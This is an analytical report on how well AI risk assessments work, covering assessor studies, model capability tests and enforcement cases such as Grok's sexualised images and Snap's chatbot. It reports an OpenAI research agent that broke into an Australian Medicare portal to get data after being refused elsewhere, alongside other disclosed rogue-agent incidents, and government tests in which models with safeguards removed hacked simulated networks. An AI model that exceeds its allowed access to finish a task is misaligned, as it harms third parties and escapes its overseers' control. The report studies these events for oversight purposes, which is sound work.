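Few comparable studies cover the people who assess catastrophic risk at AI developers or outside evaluators. Two interview studies from 2025 come close.

*Organization Matters* (2025) is based on interviews with 17 people in China who did red teaming (adversarial testing) of generative AI or worked closely with it. They included technology company staff, outside testers and university researchers, and their work covered adversarial attacks and harmful content. Interviews like these can show how organisations run their tests, but not how a developer decides that the risk of a biological weapon is acceptable.

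*Audit Cards* (2025) draws on interviews with people who build, analyse or use AI evaluations. The interviewers asked which part of an evaluation, if done badly, would make someone doubt the result, and whether developers of evaluations record their assumptions and limitations. A survey that put the same questions to a large sample of evaluators could show how common good practice is.

Surveys of expert opinion are larger, but they don't measure how well assessors work. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on 272 experts from 37 countries who estimated how severe the harm from various AI risks would be over five years. Their answers show which risks experts worry about, but a company's assessors could share those worries and still run poor tests.

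Researchers may avoid surveying and interviewing assessors because it is slow. In *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), researchers in AI safety and ethics ranked lack of time as the biggest barrier to studies of people, followed by funding and access to participants. Access is probably a bigger problem when studying people who assess catastrophic risk, since only a few companies develop the most capable models and their staff work with confidential information.

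Most of what outsiders know about evaluators' working conditions comes from analysis rather than surveys. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outside evaluators rarely get more than a few weeks and often get only days, while certification in aviation and nuclear safety takes months. The EU's Code of Practice treats 20 business days as long enough for most tests, so an evaluator with three days would have far too little time by that standard. But nobody has published figures on how many evaluations are that short.

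Better evidence may come from evaluators who work inside the companies. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work in their labs with "employee-like" privileges, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) explains how such evaluators could use interviews and questionnaires to learn about undocumented practices and gaps that staff have noticed. They could also compare employees' answers with the company's formal account. The interviews would take up staff time. Outsiders would learn little if the company could stop the evaluators from publishing, and disputes over publication have already begun.

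### What assessors can know about their own work

Assessors are good sources on how much effort went into an assessment, because they know who attended the meetings, which template they used and whether they ran out of time. Interviews can also show what assessors understand, especially when one admits to never having considered a risk. People who volunteer for a study about assessments probably take them more seriously than those who don't, so actual practice may be worse than these results suggest.

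Interviewees who don't mention a right may still recognise that it matters. One deployer in education did not bring up children's rights but agreed that they were relevant when FRA's interviewer asked. This is a good reason to put specific questions on an assessment form.

Assessors are less reliable judges of whether their system harms anyone. One deployer told FRA that two audits had found no bias in its tool for rating the risks prisoners pose. An expert said the tool appeared to give Roma prisoners systematically higher risk ratings. Readers would need the audits and the underlying data, rather than more interviews, to tell who was right.

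It is harder still to learn from assessors whether their work prevented harm. One deployer realised that a reading test might underrate children who spoke another language at home, and asked the provider to adjust the texts. This example doesn't show whether the children's scores became more accurate, or whether a teacher would have spotted the problem without an assessment.

Counting incidents would not solve this, because the law requires assessments mainly for riskier systems. Suppose 100 assessed systems cause ten incidents in a year and 100 unassessed ones cause two. The assessments might have prevented another 20 incidents, or none. Counting is useless for very unlikely catastrophes, because almost all assessors, careful or careless, will report that nothing happened. To find out whether a method helps people notice such a risk, researchers would have to give similar assessors the same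 system and change only the method.

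## What controlled tests of assessors and of models show

A few research teams have come close to such an experiment by giving people the same AI system to assess and varying the help they had. Other researchers test the AI models themselves, and developers use those tests in catastrophic-risk assessments.

### Experiments with assessors

Early tools for finding harms included cards and checklists. Players of the card game Judgement Call write imaginary user reviews of an AI product, such as a one-star complaint about privacy. Newer tools use a language model to suggest the harms. AHA! writes short stories about what could go wrong with a system, and Farsight draws a tree of affected people and risks. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) reviewed eight such tools and found that all of them help people who work alone.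 But most of the DPIA teams that Hansen and colleagues surveyed had two to seven members.

#### Teams with and without AI help

Govers and colleagues ran ten workshops with 54 people from universities and companies. Six teams listed the effects of a chatbot companion, and four did the same for an AI system that helps allocate kidneys for transplant. Half the teams could use an AI tool that offered hints, grouped ideas and showed real incidents.

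Each team used one of three methods. In a Futures Wheel, the team starts from the AI system and traces chains of consequences. In empathy mapping, it picks an affected person and writes down what that person would see, think and feel. Two of the chatbot teams had only a blank canvas. The structured methods did clearly better, so the researchers dropped the blank canvas for the kidney system. This is some of the most direct evidence that a template helps, though it comes from very few teams.

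| Ideas the teams wrote down | Chatbot, with AI | Chatbot, without AI | Kidney system, with AI | Kidney system, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 68 | 29 | 33 | 27 |
| Risks | 96 | 80 | 46 | 42 |
| Safeguards | 78 | 54 | 59 | 29 |
| Total | 242 | 163 | 138 | 98 |

Teams with AI help produced 48% more ideas about the chatbot. Govers and colleagues report a 22% increase for the kidney system, but their own counts give 41%. Most of the extra ideas were benefits and safeguards. The tool helped least with identifying risks, which matters most here. The number of risks rose by only 20% for the chatbot and 10% for the kidney system.

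Five outside raters scored each idea. They worked in law or AI engineering, and the researchers did not screen them for medical knowledge. The chatbot risks that AI-assisted teams identified scored higher for plausibility, probability and severity, but not for novelty. For the kidney system, the only clear difference was that the risks AI-assisted teams identified were more specific to that system.

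Each side had three teams for the chatbot and two for the kidney system, so one unusually talkative team could explain much of a difference between them. The team members were also strangers brought together for the study, whereas colleagues in a real organisation know the system and have a stake in it.

Govers and colleagues also noticed that the risks people thought of were more systemic and long-term than those from the AI, which mostly concerned the model's capabilities. This was their impression from reading the ideas, which they did not count. If it holds up, an organisation that lets a language model write its list of harms could overlook the society-wide harms that critics already find missing.

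#### How the scoring treats rare disasters

The raters' probability score counted towards the quality of an assessment, so a likely risk scored higher than an unlikely one. A team that thought of the benefits agency's mass register error would have scored well on severity but poorly on probability, and perhaps on plausibility too. The Futures Wheel could exclude such an event even earlier, because a team adds a consequence only if every member agrees that it is plausible.

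This scoring makes sense for a company that wants a practical list of problems to fix. But a researcher who used it could conclude that a method improves assessments even if the method made people less likely to mention a catastrophe. Testing the critics' claim would require planting a rare, severe danger in the description of a system and counting how many teams found it, which none of the trials described here did.

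#### Confidence and agreement

In the chatbot workshops, people with AI help ended up less anxious and more confident in their ability to assess risks. On a five-point scale, their comfort with using the chatbot they assessed or recommending it to a friend averaged 2.74, against 1.97 in the other teams. Both groups assessed the same chatbot, so the greater comfort is not obviously an improvement, and it may lead assessors to stop looking for risks. One participant said that team members became "less critical of what the tool said" when they used the AI help under pressure, and lack of time was the second most common complaint in the DPIA survey.

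The raters agreed fairly well, with an overall Kendall's W of 0.71 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). In *WeAudit* (2025), 45 people looked for harmful behaviour in generative AI and submitted 164 reports, which other people checked. On average, about 80% of the checkers said they could understand why the reporter found the behaviour harmful.

However, checkers who agree may all have missed the same harm. In a small number of cases, every member of the *WeAudit* research team understood the harm while most of the checkers did not. The researchers suspect that these reports came from people in marginalised groups with few members among the checkers.

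These figures also concern people who judged harms someone else had listed. They do not show whether two teams would list the same harms for the same system, which a regulator would need to know before comparing two employers' forms.

#### Whether assessments prevent harm

*Privy* (2025) randomly assigned 24 people who build AI products, none of them privacy experts, to write privacy impact assessments with either a language-model tool or a template. Thirteen privacy experts then judged the reports without knowing which one each writer had used. This design can isolate what the language model adds, but it can't show whether a template is better than nothing, because both groups had structured help.

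The *Privy* participants came from the researchers' professional networks, and selection bias is a common problem in these trials. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) points out that people who already care about responsible AI are more likely to volunteer, and that earlier studies did not control for this. A tool that works well for such volunteers may do little for a product manager who considers the form a nuisance.

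No controlled study appears to show that doing an assessment reduces harm. The trials end when participants hand in their work, and nobody then builds the system with the proposed safeguards and counts the people it hurts. Some studies measure other things, such as how well a card informs readers about an AI system's risks and benefits (*Impact Assessment Card*, 2025).

A trial that measured harm would have to be large. Suppose 10% of unassessed systems cause a serious incident in a year and assessment halves that rate. Researchers would need about 430 systems per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would need about 4.7 million per group to detect the same halving for a disaster with a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000. For catastrophes, researchers can therefore realistically test only whether assessors notice the danger and whether the safeguards work in a simulation.

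### Experiments with models

Developers can test a model directly, as often as their resources allow. The results give catastrophic-risk assessors firmer evidence than an employer gets from a workshop, and the capability thresholds in company documents depend on these results. But the tests measure only what a model can do under the conditions the testers chose.

#### Novices in a biology laboratory

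Many tests of biological risk consist of written questions. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in a real laboratory with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Between June and August 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to language models and the internet, and the other 76 to have the internet alone. The models ran without their usual safety filters. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in.

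The researchers decided in advance that their main measure would be completion of the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people in the language-model group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three. The difference was not statistically significant.

With only nine successes in total, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rate they saw in the internet group, they had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The results are compatible with language models cutting the success rate by three-quarters, multiplying it by 2.6, or anything in between.

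The models may have helped somewhat on other measures. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the language-model group succeeded, against 55% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, more people reached the step in the language-model group than in the internet group. In an analysis added afterwards, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated an improvement of about 1.4 times on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6.

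Results from written and practical tests differ widely. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to language models raised novices' accuracy on computer-based problems from about 5% to more than 17%. In the laboratory, the models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials, which a beginner may not recognise as mistakes. Both groups in Hong's trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource. A developer that relies on written questions may therefore overestimate how much its model helps a beginner.

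The trial could also understate the danger. Participants had only four hours of training in using language models, and 40% of those with access to the models never uploaded a picture of their work. A more skilled user might get more help from the same model. On the other hand, the researchers supplied an equipped laboratory and materials that someone with bad intentions would have to obtain. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

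#### Breaking into a simulated company

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, builds simulated company networks and lets models attack them. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one of these simulations, The Last Ones. The institute estimates that the attack would take human experts 20 hours.

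It then built harder networks. On 1 December, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into the hardest one.

| | April 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated network | The Last Ones: small and weakly defended | Zero Energy: stronger security, and no route in that the testers planted on purpose |
| Model | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-6.2 Astra |
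| Successful runs | 3 of 10 | 12 of 12 |
| Human help during the attack | None | None |
| People defending the network | None | None |

EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that the older GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 runs and that an unrelated technical problem stopped the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

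Several conditions made the December test easier than a real attack. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so the result shows what a model could do for someone who got around the safeguards, but not how hard it would be to get around them. Nobody was watching the network, so a model could try things that would have alerted a security team. A setup error also gave the models a head start. The result is therefore limited evidence about real companies, but the models still found a way in that the testers had not put there.

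The number of runs can also mislead. If the runs were independent, 12 successes out of 12 would support a success rate of at least 78% on this network. They are much weaker evidence about other networks, because all 12 runs attacked the same one. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by another testing organisation, Irregular, shows how much results depend on the choice of test. In its challenges on real software and hardware, the model succeeded on 39% of the hard ones and on none in the top category, "Elite".

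#### How quickly the results age

In April, the institute wrote that it could not say whether Mythos Preview would be able to attack well-defended systems. Its simulations had no active defenders and did not penalize the model for setting off alarms. Less than eight months later, models from another company broke into a hardened network in every attempt, though that network had no active defenders either.

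Some of the change came within weeks. In April, Mythos Preview had failed the AI Security Institute's other simulation. By May, the institute had tested a newer version of the model, which completed both simulations. An assessor who knew only the model's name would not have known about this difference.

The institute also measures models' "time horizons", the length of the tasks they can complete, based on how long a human expert would need. In November 2025, it estimated that time horizons for cyber tasks were doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Between two annual reviews, the horizon would almost triple at the slower pace and grow nearly sixfold at the faster one. The institute calls time horizons inexact predictors because models do poorly on some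 tasks that people can finish quickly.

A model's failure in a test goes out of date faster than a success. Once one model has broken into a hardened network, later models can probably do it too, so the December result will stay relevant. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure did not predict how its successors would perform. Hong's trial is going out of date in the same way, because participants had done most of their work before GPT-5 came out, two weeks before the trial ended. Models' behaviour is also becoming harder for testers to observe, so a test in which nothing alarming happens now justifies less confidence than it once did.

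New test results can also make other organisations' assessments out of date. The National Cyber Security Centre's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which responds to the December result, describes a change in the "risk calculus for all organisations". An employer that rated the theft of its applicants' files as unlikely in 2025 may need to change that rating in its DPIA, even if its hiring tool has not changed. An employer that reviews its DPIA only when it changes its systems would not notice that the rating might be out of date.

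#### From ability to the chance of an event

A model's success rate in a test is only one of the numbers an assessor needs to estimate the chance of harm. Suppose a model breaks into undefended test networks in 90% of runs, but in real use its safeguards stop 99% of malicious attempts, and security teams stop 80% of the attacks that get past the safeguards. Each attempt then has a 0.18% chance of success, so 10,000 attempts a year would lead to about 18 break-ins. If the safeguards stopped only 90% of attempts, there would be about 180.

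The test result is the same in both cases. Testers can use separate experiments to measure how well the safeguards hold up, but they can't measure the number of attempts in a laboratory, because it depends on criminals and governments.

Tests also suit some dangers better than others. In a simulated network, testers can check whether the model broke in. Success is harder to define for manipulation of public opinion, which the EU's Code of Practice requires developers to assess. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) describes software that produces evidence for the Code by rewriting existing test questions and setting them in new contexts. A human rater compared samples of the new versions with the originals to see whether they still tested the same harm. Most did, but the questions about manipulation were the least consistent. Model tests are therefore least reliable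 for manipulation, which of the Code's four specified risks most directly concerns elections and public debate.

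## What enforcement cases and incidents reveal

Courts and regulators usually step in once a system is in use, whereas a laboratory test ends before anyone outside the laboratory can get hurt. They can demand to see the assessment that the organisation wrote beforehand. Their findings give outsiders a rare view of these private documents and let them compare what assessors predicted with what happened.

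### Face recognition in South Wales

South Wales Police began using live face recognition in 2017. Cameras scanned passers-by, and software compared each face with a watchlist of several hundred people. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, believed the cameras had scanned him twice in Cardiff, once while he was shopping and once at a protest outside an arms fair. He sued with the support of the campaign group Liberty and lost in the High Court in 2019.

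South Wales Police had written a DPIA, as UK law on police data required, but the Court of Appeal found it deficient in *Bridges v South Wales Police* (2020). The force had assumed that it was not infringing the right to private life. The judges held that it was, because the rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. The DPIA therefore had not properly assessed the risks to people's rights or set out measures to address them.

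This fault was one of three grounds on which Bridges won. It followed from the first ground, the lack of clear rules, so a longer risk table would not have fixed it.

The remaining ground was equality law. The police had never checked whether the software made more mistakes with women or ethnic minorities, and the manufacturer kept its training data secret for commercial reasons. The judges understood the manufacturer's reasons but held that the force still had to satisfy itself about bias. An employer faces much the same problem when it buys a hiring tool from a supplier that keeps its training data secret.

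The police force had failed to investigate whether the software was biased, but the court did not find that it was. In 2023, the National Physical Laboratory tested a newer version and found no statistically significant difference in accuracy by race or sex at the settings police used, so any bias in that version was small or absent.

Bridges lost one argument relevant to harm to society. He wanted the court to weigh the effect on everyone the cameras had scanned, perhaps 500,000 people, and not only on him. The judges said that a negligible effect does not become weightier because it reaches many people: "It is not a question of simple multiplication." They did not need to decide the point, but their approach gives less weight to the number of people affected than the EDPB's template does, which lets a controller raise a risk rating when that number is very large.

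The police did not appeal. The ruling did not ban face recognition, and the force later resumed using it under revised rules.

### Snap's chatbot

In February 2023, Snap, the company behind Snapchat, gave paying users a chatbot called My AI, which used OpenAI's language technology. Snap opened it to everyone that April. Many of Snapchat's users were aged 13 to 17. Snap had carried out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before the launch.

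The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, investigated Snap's chatbot and said in a preliminary notice in October 2023 that Snap had not adequately assessed its risks, particularly to children. If the regulator had confirmed that view, it could have ordered Snap to stop processing UK users' data for the chatbot until Snap had completed an adequate assessment. Snap redid the assessment in much more detail, and the regulator was satisfied with the new version and closed the case in May 2024.

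The threat of an order clearly improved Snap's data protection impact assessment (DPIA). Its effect on teenagers is harder to judge, because the regulator did not publish a comparison of the chatbot's replies before and after. A DPIA is supposed to be completed before launch, but My AI had been available to all Snapchat users for about a year by the time the regulator accepted this one.

### Grok's sexualised images

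Grok is a chatbot from the AI company xAI. People can use it in its own app, inside the social network X, or by tagging @Grok in a public thread, where everyone can see the reply. X Corp., which runs the network, has had the same owner as xAI since March 2025.

In late December 2025, users began asking Grok to undress people, including children, in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, including more than 23,000 of children. Press estimates were lower, at about 1.8 million.

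#### What the companies had assessed

The fullest account of X Corp.'s and xAI's paperwork is the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026). Canada's privacy law for companies does not expressly require an impact assessment, but the commissioner examined the ones the companies had. The companies released the image features in stages.

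| Date | Change | Assessment of that change |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Grok on X can generate images, using another company's model | None by X Corp. |
| December 2024 | xAI's own image model, Aurora, replaces it | X Corp. assessed Aurora |
| March–April 2025 | @Grok can generate images in public threads, then edit them | None; xAI thought it unnecessary |
| July 2025 | A new model, Grok Imagine, preserves faces better when it edits a photo | X Corp. added it to its assessment in March 2026 |
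| December 2025 | An "Edit Image" button appears on pictures on X, including other people's | None by X Corp. before launch |

xAI also had a general assessment of Grok. It saw no need for a separate one on @Grok because the account involved no new data processing and only gave people another way to reach existing services. The commissioner accepted the point about processing but not the conclusion. An image made in the app stays private unless the user shares a link, while @Grok posts its image to everyone who can see the thread. Most of the abuse that caused the outcry took place through @Grok.

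X Corp. had assessed an older image model, and xAI had assessed the chatbot in general. Neither had studied what would happen when anyone on a large social network could alter a stranger's photo and publish the result in one step. A model's developer and an employer using the model can also leave a risk like this unassessed, but here one parent company owned both companies.

xAI's assessors had identified the general harm, writing that a language model could produce photorealistic images for sexual exploitation or blackmail. Besides existing safeguards, they relied on limiting how much people could do without logging in, so that a "bad actor" would need an account that xAI could close. They rated the periodic generation of sexualised deepfakes as a "low" risk.

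They had imagined a few offenders and did not consider that many users might offend at once. Closing accounts is a reasonable response to a few offenders but a poor one to many. If Grok produced 6,000 such images an hour and each offender made five, xAI would have had to find and close 1,200 accounts every hour.

The assessors misjudged how many people would use the tool to make sexualised pictures of real people, and the scale of that misuse turned a familiar privacy harm into a society-wide one. Critics of rights-based assessment usually describe a different failure. Each of these pictures harms an identifiable individual, so the harm belongs in any privacy assessment, and it was not a remote possibility.

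#### What Canada's commissioner could do

X Corp. and xAI began investigating on 28 December but did not restrict @Grok's image tools until 8 January. When X Corp. updated its assessment in March, it cited the incident as evidence that its response procedure worked, but the commissioner disagreed. X Corp. also reported that violations had fallen by about half, but did not say how many there had been.

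In June 2026 the commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, found that both companies had broken the law by using people's images without valid consent and for an inappropriate purpose. He recommended that they suspend the image tool until they could show that their safeguards worked, but they refused. His office cannot fine companies or issue binding orders. "I can't force them to do it," Dufresne said, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law* (2026). The companies did agree to yearly independent third-party audits and to a formal process for anticipating privacy problems in new products.

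#### The European Commission's question

The EU's Digital Services Act requires X to assess society-wide risks. The European Commission opened an investigation into X on 26 January 2026. According to *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the Commission is investigating whether X diligently assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's features, and whether X sent it a special risk report before launching any feature with a "critical impact" on X's risk profile.

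None of X's three annual reports mentioned or assessed Grok as a risk, according to Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*. One report classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item" because X considered its controls adequate. X also treated the protection of minors mostly as a matter of checking ages and controlling what young users can reach, which may not protect a child who has no account but appears in someone else's photograph.

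Vergnolle concludes from the legal and technical links between Grok and X that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, and that X should have covered it in its assessment either way. X could argue that Grok was not its service to assess, because xAI operates the @Grok account and the "Edit Image" button sent people to xAI's website. xAI also told the Canadian commissioner that the account is in many ways like any other user's. Vergnolle's reading is the better one, since X displayed the button on its users' pictures and gave the results an audience.

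The duty to file a special report is harder to apply. Grok's image features arrived in five steps, and X could argue that each was too small to count as critical. The Commission would then have to show that at least one step was large enough, or that X should have considered them together.

As of early December 2026, the Commission had not announced a decision. These cases take a long time. The Commission opened proceedings against Meta in April 2024 and reached a preliminary view on scam advertisements only on 3 December 2026, according to *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026). It preliminarily found that Meta had not properly assessed how severe and how probable the risk from these advertisements was, and that the risk had stayed largely unchanged over Meta's first four annual reports even though the company had identified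 it. Meta can still reply before any final decision.

#### The Irish and British inquiries

X's EU headquarters are in Dublin, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) is its lead data protection regulator in the EU. On 17 February, the DPC (2026) announced an inquiry into whether X had complied with four articles of the GDPR, including Article 35 on DPIAs. The inquiry, which appears to be still open, could produce a ruling on whether a company needs a new DPIA when it adds a generative tool to an existing service.

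Even if X loses on Article 35, the missing or inadequate DPIA may not account for the largest fine. The maximum fine is 2% of worldwide turnover for breaching that article and 4% for processing personal data unlawfully. A company that worries only about fines therefore has more reason to avoid the harm than to document it well.

Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, is investigating X under the Online Safety Act. Law Society Gazette's *British watchdog opens Grok AI illegal-content probe* (2026) reports that one question was whether X updated its risk assessment before making significant changes. On 14 October, Ofcom narrowed the case to duties on illegal content and on complaints, according to Digital Policy Alert. The case may still cover the duty to assess illegal content.

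EU legislators banned AI tools for making non-consensual sexual images before any of these outcomes were known. The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) announced that the ban, a new prohibition in the AI Act, has applied since 2 December. A ban removes the need to agree on whether the risk is low. Vergnolle questions whether another rule will help more than vigorously enforcing the existing ones.

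### The Medicare breach

The Grok cases concern people who misused a product. In June 2026, by contrast, an AI agent broke into an Australian government website during a task unrelated to hacking. The website, the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, publishes figures on the country's public health insurance. Services Australia, which runs Medicare, is responsible for the site.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the government submitted to parliament. OpenAI was using an internal agent without the usual safeguards of its public models to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency. It then found a way to make the Medicare portal's server carry out its instructions without a password.

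| Date in 2026, Australian time | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident after reviewing billions of past runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox that Services Australia keeps for security tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff see the email |
| 15 September | They confirm that the weakness exists |
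| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach |

The agent read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence of access to patient records, personal information or passwords. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised the company's response when the government disclosed the breach, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026). The government has since set up a taskforce, and the incident has strengthened its case for an AI safety law in 2027.

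#### What the agency had assessed

Since 2018, Australian federal agencies have had to write a privacy impact assessment for any project with a high privacy risk. Public accounts of the breach do not mention one for the portal, and there may never have been one. The portal exists to publish statistics, so officials could reasonably have considered its privacy risk low.

IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work* quotes a national audit that found the agency's privacy arrangements "fall short of its risk profile and emerging risks". But the audit covered the agency's handling of client information in general, so it is weak evidence about this website.

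If officials had written an assessment, they could have listed the risk of a break-in under unauthorised access by outsiders, a standard entry on such forms, without knowing anything about AI. They would probably have rated it unlikely, because a human criminal has little to gain from a statistics portal. The agent, however, had a reason to go there because it had been told to find figures on medical spending.

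None of the AI-specific assessments would have applied to Services Australia, because it was not using the agent. It had no contract with OpenAI for the agent, no supplier documents and no way to limit what the agent could do. In the invented benefits case, the agency at least knew which assistant it had connected to the register.

#### What the developer had assessed

OpenAI's safety framework sets thresholds for the ability to carry out cyberattacks, so the company had a place to record that a model could break into a server. California's rules on internal use may also have covered the agent, but any summary OpenAI filed with the state is confidential. No assessment of this agent or its research task appears to be public, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone at the company had considered that the agent might attack a website to complete the task.

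The thresholds lead developers to focus on much larger events. An intrusion that exposed some program settings falls far below California's minimum for a catastrophic risk. An assessor could correctly conclude that the agent posed no catastrophic risk and still release it onto the internet able and inclined to break into a government server. The reporting rules probably did not require OpenAI to notify Australia either, since nobody was hurt and the portal was outside both California and the EU.

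The agency's form would have had an entry for the break-in, and the developer's framework had one for the ability that made it possible. Neither would have prompted anyone to connect a routine research task with an attack on a third party. A developer could add such a prompt to its internal assessments fairly easily, for example by listing which outside systems an agent can reach and what it may do when one of them refuses access.

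An assessment that a company completes just before release also comes too late to prevent harm during training. OpenAI found the incident in a review of evaluation and training runs, which take place before a model's release.

#### The other published incidents

By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). When the hack of Hugging Face became public in July, Science Media Centre's *EXPERT REACTION* repeated the description of it as an "unprecedented incident". The Medicare breach had already happened by then, although OpenAI may not yet have discovered it.

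### Why the cases give no failure rate

Regulators and courts mostly examine assessments that somebody has complained about, so their findings don't show how common deficient assessments are. If organisations wrote 100,000 DPIAs for AI systems, and regulators read 50 after complaints and found 40 deficient, the deficient share of all 100,000 could be anything from 0.04% to 99.99%. The EU supervisor's 2024 review of DPIAs is a better guide because it did not start from complaints.

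OpenAI's cases are also hard to turn into a rate. If its security team reviewed 2 billion runs and all 19 cases came from that review, the rate would be about 1 in 105 million. But some cases may have come from elsewhere, and nobody outside the company knows how many incidents the reviewers missed. A company that searches harder will also find more incidents, so it will look worse than one that doesn't search.

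Like published collections, enforcement cases leave out the harms that assessors prevented. If another company planned a button like X's and dropped the idea after reading its own privacy assessment, no regulator would have had a reason to investigate.

It is also unclear how much better assessments would have changed the outcome in the cases that became public. xAI and X Corp. refused to suspend their image tool after reports of millions of sexualised pictures. A "high" rating in a private document a year earlier might have had no more effect than those reports, unless someone with the power to delay the launch had read it. In the South Wales case, by contrast, the police assessed the system badly, but later tests did not find the bias that the police had failed to look for.

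A single case can refute a general claim. xAI's assessment lists deliberate misuse by outsiders as a danger, which disproves the idea that privacy assessors never consider it. The assessment also shows that naming a danger does not ensure a sensible rating.

There are no cases to study for catastrophes, because no disaster has tested the EU's rules on systemic risk or California's SB 53, and New York's act is not yet in force. A first year without a disaster is almost no evidence that these laws work, because most years would probably pass without one even if the laws didn't exist.

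Smaller incidents can at least show how quickly companies detect a problem and warn the people affected. OpenAI took up to 54 days to record the Medicare breach and another 29 days to send an email about it, which went unread for almost 36 hours.
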